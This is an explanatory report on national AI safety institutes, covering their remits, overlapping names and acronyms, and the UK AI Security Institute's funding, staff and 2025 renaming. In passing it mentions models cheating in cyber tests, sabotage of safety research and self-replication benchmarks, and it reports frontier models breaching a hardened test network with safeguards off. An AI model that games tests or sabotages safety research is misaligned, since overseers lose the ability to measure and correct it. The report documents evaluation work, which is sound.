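# National AI safety institutes: their names, their remits and the network that links them

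## What a national AI safety institute is and which governments have one

A national AI safety institute is a public body that a government has assigned to evaluate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or research its risks. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023. The United States and Singapore set up similar bodies at around the same time, and other governments followed. Their staff test what AI models can do and study how the models could cause harm. They report to ministers and the companies concerned, and publish some of their work.

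The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from November 2024 and has ten members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Some take part through a ministry or office rather than a dedicated institute, and the network's mission statement describes its members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The European Commission, the EU's executive, represents the Union, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources sent representatives to a network meeting in Vancouver. A government can also have an institute without belonging to the network. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, counts India among the countries with one, and Germany's National Security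 Council decided in June 2026 to create another.

Governments keep changing the official names of these bodies, so this report identifies each one by its country. The British body replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American one is on its third name. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order has confused some of them. In this report, "the UK institute" is the one founded in November 2023 and now called the AI Security Institute. "The US centre" is the body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. "The Canadian institute" is the one Canada founded in November 2024, and "the network" is the group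 of ten, whatever its current title.

### Why governments wanted technical staff of their own

In June 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher, the chair of the UK institute recalled in a progress report from the AI Security Institute (2024). Nearly everyone who understood the most capable models in detail worked for the companies that built them. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, described the consequences. Most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers did their own safety research, but they had no common standard of quality and no clear channel for telling a government what they had found.

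Besides ignorance, there was the problem of conflict of interest. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British team that became the UK institute, argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since otherwise the companies risked "marking their own homework". This argument supports an outside evaluator, but not necessarily a public one, because a university or an independent firm could also be neutral. The case for a state body rests more on secrecy. An evaluator needs classified information to judge whether a model would help somebody build a chemical weapon or attack a power grid, and the department concluded that only governments could run such evaluations.

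*National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, connected the new bodies to the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time the effects are plain, the technology is hard to change. A body that gathers evidence early can shorten the wait for that knowledge. Governments also needed staff to carry out testing they had promised. On 2 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, a number of countries and the leading developers agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, according to the UK government.

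The UK's AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff, by its own count, who advise the government on AI. In late November 2026, the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could come to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, a judgement it called highly uncertain. It also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham took the letter to a parliamentary committee. In the same days he telephoned or met the heads of two AI companies and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government's advisers can assess the evidence themselves, but the companies still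 hold some of it.

### The basic terms, and one evaluation from question to decision

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. No official list exists, and the boundary moves as new models are released. In its first year, the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, chose to test systems it expected to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk.

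An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The cheapest kind is a set of questions or tasks that a computer marks automatically. Evaluators can also give a model software tools and a long task to finish by itself, or have specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from it (red teaming). In an uplift study, they compare people who use the model with people who have only, say, an internet search. The UK institute's early plan was to start with the automatic tests, which take a few days, and move on to specialists and human studies, which can take weeks, only if the first results looked worrying.

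*Pre-deployment testing* is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it, so that the developer can fix weaknesses before the public has access. Testing after release is also useful, because a developer may later connect the model to new tools, or outsiders may find new ways around its safeguards. A government body usually gets early access through a *voluntary agreement*, under which a developer lets it test models without being legally required to. The US centre has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A body's *remit* is what its government has told or authorised it to do.

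A recent British test illustrates most of these terms. By April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had partly answered whether a frontier model could break into a reasonably well-defended computer network without human help. It had built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and laid out a 32-step route from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the route. But the simulated company was small and weakly defended, and the testers had planted the way in, so the result left open how a model would fare against better security.

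The institute therefore built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on every attempt. The institute ran all three with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure what the models are capable of, not how much help an ordinary customer could get from the public versions, where the safeguards are on.

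Evaluations can inform decisions by organisations that have networks to defend. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) advised that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". In practice, that means redoing old risk assessments. According to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, a summary by the British IT security firm fromIT, the agency considers an analysis from 2025 or earlier likely out of date. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited time settle, before testing anything, which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and what results would change the next step. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that advice.

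### Four jobs that such a body may hold

Most people associate these institutes with testing models, and the Zero Energy exercise is a fair example. Such tests produce findings about particular models at a particular time.

Research is a separate job, which a body can do itself or pay others to do. The UK institute does both. Its founding document justified the research on the grounds that evaluations alone could not make AI safe and might be inherently limited as a way of assessing risk. Research produces results that outlast any one model, such as better measurement methods or new safeguards. It also requires less from developers, because much of it needs no access to unreleased models.

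Some bodies help write standards, the specifications and procedures that let different people build or measure something in the same way. The US centre's remit includes this work. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it develops guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and works with NIST staff to help industry write voluntary standards. The centre also tests models for national security risks, so it does at least two of the four jobs.

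Enforcing law changes a body's relations with companies more than any other job, because an enforcer can demand information, order changes and punish refusal. None of the six functions listed on the US centre's page involves enforcement, and the UK institute's founding document rules it out. By contrast, the European Commission, also a member of the network, has an AI Office that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Two members can therefore agree on how to test a model even though only one of them could fine its developer.

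### How an institute differs from a regulator, a standards body and a private evaluator

An institute of the British type produces findings but, unlike a regulator, has no legal authority to make firms act on them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the UK institute was "not a regulator", would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and would not declare any system safe. The refusal to declare systems safe is partly a scientific judgement. In its early lessons, the institute described the science of evaluation as too young to support a certificate of safety, because testers can rarely be sure that they have drawn out everything a model can do. A pass therefore shows only that the model passed those tests, on that occasion, with that amount of effort from the testers.

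Wählisch thinks this arrangement has a serious weakness. An institute may discover a dangerous capability but be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or submit the model for retesting. It also needs the company's cooperation for the next test, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. The company can advertise that a government tested its model without disclosing what the testers found. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action when its new institute finds a serious threat, and when bodies such as the Federal Office for Information Security or the European AI Office must become involved.

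Others, including Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, would keep the new institute well away from regulation and give it a narrow research remit. Bitkom's members have an obvious interest in that, but there is also a respectable argument for it, a version of which the UK institute's founders made. They argued that developers share more with a trusted intermediary. A company may hesitate to show an unfinished model to officials who could penalise it for what they see. The two positions are less opposed than they look, since Wählisch's proposal would let the institute do the testing and another body issue the orders, though it would add a duty to pass on serious findings.

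A standards body is less directly involved with any single product. It gets experts and companies to agree on a text that others then apply to many products, often by choice. Institutes do similar work when they publish guidance. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document for outside evaluators, which gives voluntary advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and eliciting a model's best performance. The UK institute may soon go further, because the Prime Minister's Office has announced that it will publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

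Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, sketch separate roles for two existing bodies. The UK institute would help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. They acknowledge that even this role would take the institute beyond its present remit as a security research body and would need a political decision.

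Private evaluators, such as the British firms Apollo Research and Faculty AI, can do much the same technical work as an institute, sometimes with the same software. The UK institute gives away its testing framework, Inspect, which independent evaluators and several other national institutes use. Private evaluators ordinarily lack access to state secrets and direct contact with ministers. They differ less from an institute in their access to models. The UK institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so it has to rely on the developer's goodwill, as a private firm does.

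## Telling the institutes apart by name

In a document from early 2026, "CAISI" can stand for a Canadian body or an American one. "AISI" is more ambiguous, because six governments use it. The table gives the names as of 6 December 2026 for the network's members and for India and China.

| Country | Current name | Acronym | Former names | Parent body | Web domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | AISI | – | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | industry.gov.au |
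| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | CAISI (in French, ICSIA) | – | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | ised-isde.canada.ca |
| European Union | European AI Office | – | – | European Commission | digital-strategy.ec.europa.eu |
| France | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | INESIA | – | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprise | sgdsn.gouv.fr (parent's site) |
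| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | AISI or J-AISI | – | Information-technology Promotion Agency | aisi.go.jp |
| Kenya | No separate institute; a ministry takes part | – | – | Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy | ict.go.ke |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | AISI or SG AISI | Digital Trust Centre (took on the institute's role in May 2024) | Nanyang Technological University | sgaisi.sg |
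| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | AISI | – | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | aisi.re.kr |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | AISI | Frontier AI Taskforce (2023); AI Safety Institute (November 2023 to February 2025) | Cabinet Office; until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | aisi.gov.uk |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | CAISSI | US AI Safety Institute (2023 to June 2025); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025 to autumn 2026) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce | nist.gov |
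| India (outside the network) | IndiaAI Safety Institute | AISI | – | IndiaAI Mission, under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | indiaai.gov.in |
| China (outside the network) | China AI Safety and Development Association | CnAISDA | – | No single ministry; a group of research institutions | cnaisi.cn |

The network also changed its name in December 2025, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

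### Five checks

To work out which body a document means, go through these checks in order and stop when only one candidate is left.

1. Date. Find out when the author wrote the passage, and strike out every name that did not exist yet. "CAISSI" cannot occur before the autumn of 2026, and an American "CAISI" cannot occur before June 2025.
2. Country. Look for places, politicians and other agencies in the surrounding text. Headlines often leave the country out, so read past them.
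3. Parent ministry or agency. This is often steadier than the name. The US centre has had three names and one parent. When it became CAISI, NIST (2025) told its audience that the centre would "continue to operate within NIST".
4. Web address. The domain, the part before the first single slash, shows whose website it is. The rest of the address may preserve a name that the body gave up years ago.
5. Full name. Compare it with the table word by word.

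The full name comes last because it is the least reliable clue. Governments change it, journalists shorten it, and translators sometimes have to guess. French *sécurité* and German *Sicherheit* can each mean "safety" or "security", so a German *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* can become an "AI safety institute" or an "AI security institute" in English.

### Acronyms with more than one owner

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which dates from November 2024, was the first to use the acronym "CAISI". Seven months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also abbreviated "CAISI". The two bodies then shared the acronym for more than a year.

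They also do similar work, which makes it harder to notice that the acronym refers to two bodies. A footnote citing "CAISI guidance on evaluation, 2026" could refer to either. Both belong to the network, take part in joint tests with other countries, and advise outsiders on evaluation. Early in 2026 the US centre published a draft on best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, according to NIST. In July the Canadian institute published a blog post on what information evaluators should share.

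The other organisations mentioned nearby usually show which CAISI is meant. The Canadian institute draws on the National Research Council of Canada and on CIFAR, a research organisation that runs a "CAISI Research Program" for it. Its email address combines the English acronym with the French one, ICSIA, which no other institute in the table uses. References to NIST, the Department of Commerce or the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, point to the American centre.

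Britain's AI Safety Institute kept the acronym AISI when it became the AI Security Institute, so an undated British reference to AISI can stand for either name, though it always means the same organisation. GOV.UK's *AI Safety Institute*, the entry for the old name, gives the closing date as 14 February 2025 and the reason as "changed_name", and links to the successor. The entry's status field is "closed", so anyone who reads only that field may wrongly conclude that Britain abolished its institute.

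Britain shares the abbreviation AISI with Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and shared it with the United States until June 2025. The full name helps little, since most of these bodies are called "AI Safety Institute", with or without a country in front. The domain is a better guide because its ending identifies the country, as in aisi.gov.uk, aisi.go.jp and aisi.re.kr.

### Old pages with new names

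A search for only one of the US centre's three acronyms will miss part of its output. The address nist.gov/aisi dates from the centre's time as the AI Safety Institute, but the page now has CAISSI's name at the top. The page also lists a "CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2", because the centre was still called CAISI when it assessed that Chinese model, which came out in June 2026. In its general news list, NIST asks for comments on a CAISSI draft until February 2027 and, further down, reports what CAISI found about another Chinese model in April 2026.

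Dates on web pages can mislead too. NIST created its general page on artificial intelligence on 2 June 2017 and edited it on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump ordered the renaming (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). A citation tool that picks up the creation date will cite the page as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), which wrongly suggests that the agency adopted the phrase nine years earlier than it did. For the date check, the date of the last edit is more useful than the date of first publication, and an archived copy is more useful than either.

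The order also gives "superintelligence" in the centre's current name a much wider meaning than the technology industry's usual one, a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella explains that the order's term covers whatever the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence, including machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations toward goals that people have set. The "SI systems" on CAISSI's page are therefore ordinary AI systems. Likewise, its draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* is about how much help people get from AI, and it applies even if no superintelligence exists.

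In Britain, the institute's parent department currently needs careful checking. On 22 July 2026 the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that the AI Security Institute would move to the Cabinet Office and that other departments would take over the work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Four months later the institute's website still had a footer placing it in the old department, for instance below de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute's two directors signed. A formal announcement is better evidence than a footer, since a government can move an institute without updating its website.

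The Canadian institute's home page still uses the network's old name, even though it lists a blog post from July 2026. It also links to an agreement between Australia and the "Department of Industry of Canada". That is the legal title of the institute's parent, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, so both names refer to the same department.

### Names that only resemble an institute's

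Proposed laws are a common source of false matches. In June 2026 the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) proposed a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. The real centre was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so both names shorten to CAISI. The amendment itself mixes up the two names, with "Security" in the section that creates the centre and "Standards" in that section's table of contents entry. Lieu's earlier bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), has "Standards" in both places, and its section has the same number, 5304.

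Both texts describe a CAISI with listed duties, an authorised budget and an expiry date, which someone reading only part of the text may mistake for the existing centre. The phrase "shall establish" near the top of each section shows that the bill would create the centre it describes. If Congress passed such a bill, the centre could have one name in law and another on its website, because Trump's order applies only to non-statutory documents.

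Private organisations can sound official. The Center for AI Safety, or CAIS, has an acronym one letter short of CAISI, but it dates from 2022, before any government had an institute. It is well known for a May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by hundreds of professors and several heads of AI companies. The statement did not bind any government. The Alan Turing Institute in London is easier to confuse with Britain's AI Security Institute. It is the national institute for data science and AI, the UK government founded it in 2015 and pays for most of it, and since 2025 it has concentrated on defence and national security. The two organisations are separate, and the Turing Institute does not represent Britain in the network.

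Governments also reuse names. The UK institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce. In July 2026 the British government created an "AI Taskforce" in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the following month it put Ollie Ilott in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The new taskforce handles the government's overall AI strategy and is neither a revival of the old one nor a new name for the institute. The clearest proof that the taskforce and the institute are separate is that Jade Leung was given a post in each, as Security Advisor to the taskforce and Vice-Chair of the institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

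The American counterpart is the "Super Intelligence Force", which CBS News covers in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It is not part of NIST and is not CAISSI. Giella refers to a "Super Intelligence Task Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and credits it with new guidance on AI compliance. But the link in that sentence leads to the Justice Department's website, and the wording of its URL indicates that the guidance came from a Justice Department task force on super intelligence. There may well be two task forces, but only a founding document for each could settle whether there are.

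### Three published sentences

On 13 February 2026 NIST reported that "In December 2025, CAISI hosted Network members" in San Diego. Canada and the United States were both using that acronym at the time. The location suggests an American host but does not prove it, because the members were meeting alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and any of them could have organised the session. The sentence appears on nist.gov, so CAISI here means the US centre. If someone copied it into a Canadian briefing without a link, readers would lose the best clue to which CAISI it means.

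In May 2025, Axios ran the headline *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, which was ambiguous and turned out to be wrong. It names no country. The date rules out Britain, whose institute had dropped "Safety" from its name in February, but leaves the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The article identifies the institute as the American one, under NIST. The new name is not in the table because Axios was relying on two unnamed people who described a plan, and in June the commerce secretary announced a different name. The headline is good evidence of what officials were considering in May, but not that a Center for AI Safety and Leadership ever existed. Axios also wrote that "AISI was left out of a Paris AI summit", which many readers would take to be about the British institute if it were quoted alone.

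The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the network's change of name in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), published on 9 December 2025, the week after the San Diego meeting. The trade news service MLex covered the change the same day in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Some secondary accounts misdate it to February 2026.

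The wrong date probably comes from a February 2026 blog post in which the AI Security Institute followed the network's new name with "formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes". The post does not announce the change, and "formerly" shows only that the name had changed by then. The network added to the confusion by publishing a list of evaluation practices the same month, which introduced many people to its new name.

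UKTN's headline about the December announcement, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025), is also misleading, because read literally it means that several institutes changed their names together. The article's first sentence makes clear that the coalition was rebranding itself, and its members kept their existing names. MLex avoided the problem by putting the network's full name in its headline.

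### Whether mix-ups have done harm

No documented case of harm from confusing two of these bodies has turned up, but official terminology is inconsistent. Giella found that American officials were mostly complying with the order on "Super Intelligence", but that several departments used both that term and "AI", sometimes on one page. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure AI supply chains, uses "Super Intelligence" in its description and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", so federal and state documents on the same subject now use different terms.

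The lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that mix-ups are harmless. An agency that receives a letter meant for another government has little reason to publicise it, and a wrong attribution in a policy paper may go unnoticed. The more likely harm is a false belief about an institute's powers. Someone who mistakes the "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in a bill for the existing American centre will think that centre has duties Congress has not given it. Someone who confuses the two CAISIs may expect Canada's institute to defend American companies against foreign regulation, which is part of the US centre's remit.

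### Citing a renamed body, and naming a new one

A citation should give the name the body had when it published the document, along with its country and current name. A reference to the American test of a DeepSeek model might begin "US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI), 2026". Titles and quotations should keep the old name, because a reader who searches for a title with the new name may never find the document. In running text, the country should always come before the acronym. NIST describes a joint exercise by "UK AISI" and "CAISI", giving the country only for the first. That is clear enough on an American government website, but it would not be in a paper about the network.

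A description of an institute's work needs a date as well as a name. A new name sometimes comes with a new remit, so a sentence that was true of the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 may be false of its successor, CAISI. An institute can also change without being renamed, as the British one did when it moved between departments. It helps to record the date you read a web page and save a copy, because NIST can reword even a page from 2017 at any time.

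Anyone naming a new institute, as Germany will soon have to, should first search for the acronym. Adding the country's initial does not guarantee a unique one. Canada's institute became CAISI, with C for "Canadian", and the American one later took the same acronym, with C for "Center". A longer prefix, as in Singapore's "SG AISI", is safer, and so is an unusual acronym. France's INESIA is the best example in the table, though its full French title is long.

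The British institute, the American centre and the network all dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and a future government could drop "security" just as quickly. A name based on an activity, such as evaluation or measurement, should last longer because it is not tied to a political priority. Such names can be hard to remember, though, and few people will remember all of the network's present title. Where English is not the main language, founders should also set an official English name on the first day, so that translators don't create competing versions. They should choose a web address that will still make sense if the name changes, and keep it working afterwards with a note like the British one, which gives the old name, the date it ended and a link to the new one.

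## How the United Kingdom built its institute

The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. ("Foundation model" is a slightly older term for a large general-purpose model.) The taskforce was modelled on the team that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Ministers wanted it to make foundation models safe, but also to build up British capability in them and find uses for them in public services. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June.

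The team soon made safety its priority. By September it was calling itself the Frontier AI Taskforce and hiring researchers to test models. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. The founding document gave the institute three functions: testing advanced models, doing research, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. The department kept the work on public services and British capability. The change took about seven months and did not need an Act of Parliament.

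### Money, staff and computing power

In the founding document, the government promised to fund the institute each year at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. By May 2026 the institute was backed by £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The article compares this with the roughly $10 million that the US centre was due to receive in 2026, although the British figure seems to cover several years. Even spread over the seven years from 2023 to 2030, the £360 million would come to nearly $70 million a year, about seven times the American sum.

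The institute's latest additional funding is £120 million, which the Chancellor announced in October 2026 for testing, research and developing technical standards. The institute's entry in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify how many years this money covers. In November, the Prime Minister's Office wrote that the Budget had put another £500 million behind "testing frontier AI" and several other things, including cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This larger sum is not the institute's budget. Some of the October package goes to separate bodies, such as a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats.

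The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher in June 2023. According to AISI's blog, the institute added 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024, when it also announced an office in San Francisco. By July 2026, according to DSIT's annual report, it had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026).

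The institute competes for these people with companies that pay more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has still done well at drawing top technical talent into government. Its staff are civil servants, and the law normally requires departments to appoint them on merit after a fair and open competition, which takes time. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees that rule, can allow exceptions. To support their view, Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a January 2026 Commission article on urgent and specialist recruitment for a government priority.

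The government promised the new institute priority access to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer then planned for Bristol. The University of Bristol launched the machine in July 2025. The promise was for priority on a shared computer, not a fixed allocation, so the size of Isambard-AI is a poor guide to what the institute can run on it.

Evaluators usually cap the computing power available in a test to an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself. The institute found in 2026 that raising those caps changed how capable the agents appeared and how hard a task they could solve. An evaluator who runs short of computing power may therefore underrate a model. The institute has since released a tool, optstop, that ends a test early where the estimate is precise and keeps it running where uncertainty is high.

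### A laboratory inside a ministry

The UK institute is a directorate, a division of a government department with no legal existence of its own. Ministers could therefore set it up without waiting for a bill to pass, and in July 2026 they could move it to the Cabinet Office by announcement. This status doesn't seem to have slowed its scientific work. The institute released its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star.

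A directorate is also close to ministers. Andy Burnham received de Zoete and Burnikell's letter about AI outpacing human control on 29 November 2026, and the next day he read two passages from it to a committee of senior MPs. The transcript, which the Labour MP Liam Byrne posted online in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), shows that one passage was about companies using AI to build their next models and the evidence that this was speeding up development. An outside research group can also write to a Prime Minister, but its words would rarely enter a parliamentary record within a day.

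Access to the security agencies' secret information was part of the original case for a state evaluator. The institute works closely with the government's experts on cyber security and defence science, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). An independent foundation could arrange something similar, with vetted staff and secure rooms, but it would have to negotiate for access that a part of government gets more or less by default.

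The same informality is the institute's main weakness. No statute defines its purpose, secures its money or protects its directors. A minister can change its remit in a speech, as happened in February 2025, and a later minister could close it just as informally. A subtler problem is that publication of its advice can depend on the Prime Minister. The letter to Burnham became public because the Prime Minister asked the institute to publish it, and it supported a case he wanted to make. A Prime Minister embarrassed by such a letter might not have asked.

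So far the institute has come through political change well. It outlived the Conservative government that founded it, and Burnham, who leads a Labour one, gave Sunak the credit and called the institute "a global asset". This is good evidence of support in both main parties, but such support is less durable than a statutory duty. Even a statute, though, could not control US decisions about access to American models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) covers the reversal, which was also Washington's decision.

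### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

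When it took its new name, the institute also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home office, the interior ministry, on crimes that AI makes easier. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and how to stop it. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, on the risks of frontier models. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) described this work as assessing "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning knowledge that serves both peaceful and military ends.

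Kyle also wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" because his department dealt with those elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely. Neither, as he described it, involves testing frontier models for bias before release. A model could therefore undergo the government's most thorough technical examination without anyone checking whether it treats groups of people differently.

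Kyle's letter kept in scope the older concern that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. On this point it cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers publish them openly.

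Officials have given different accounts of how much changed. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the announcement, which also called the occasion a "reset". Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), Kyle said the name better reflected priorities the team had always had. But at the end of that year Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, wrote in its review of 2025 that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which suggests that its priorities had changed.

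### The criticism, and what the institute has published since

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that often criticises the AI industry, responded through its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, whose main concern was military use. Khlaaf (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier models in defence and national security. Using them there brings its own dangers, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the prospect that the British institute might investigate such risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear these systems for use before they were ready. She argued that the evaluation they needed had to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

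That last demand was awkward for the government. On the day of the renaming, it had also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, on using AI in public services and scientific research. Another unit of the department, Sovereign AI, ran that partnership, but the same minister was in charge of both units.

Kyle did not mention AI Now in his letter and statement of 24 February. He answered the complaint that bias was no longer getting attention by pointing to other programmes, and he also addressed the fear that the institute would neglect risks from the models themselves. He offered Khlaaf nothing on independence. His statement described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading developers, which is close to the opposite of what she had asked for.

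The table sorts some of the entries on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 by subject, as a rough check on whether the institute's work changed.

| Subject | Before the renaming | Since the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Tests of leading models (May 2024); template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities (November 2024) | Cheating by models in cyber tests (July 2026); comparisons of open and closed models (2026) |
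| Biology and chemistry | Tests of leading models (May 2024) | Data filtering as a safeguard for biological models; AI agents rebuilding biological tools (both October 2026) |
| Crime | No title | AI-generated child sexual abuse material (December 2025); fraud and cybercrime (early 2026) |
| Loss of human control | Plans for research on safety cases (August 2024) | A benchmark of self-replication (spring 2025); sabotage of safety research (April 2026) |
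| Influence on people | Whether people want human-like AI (September 2024) | Chatbots and voters (September 2025); persuasion (December 2025); sycophancy (April 2026) |
| Wider effects on society | Grants opened for "systemic" safety (October 2024) | Twenty grants awarded (April 2025); productivity at work (February 2026) |
| Bias and discrimination | No title | No title |

Crime is the clear addition, and it matches what Kyle announced. Most of the older subjects continued, including several that have little to do with national security in the ordinary sense, such as whether chatbots flatter their users. According to a summary by the trade association techUK (2025), the research agenda of May 2025 still covered human control, disruption of society and the manipulation of opinion. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, a fund for research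 on making AI systems act as people intend, with £27 million from the institute and its partners.

Titles are a crude measure, because a general post about evaluation methods may have included an example on bias, and the institute doesn't publish everything it does. Still, the list fits a modest reading of the renaming, in which the institute took on one subject and disowned another that had never been prominent in its publications.

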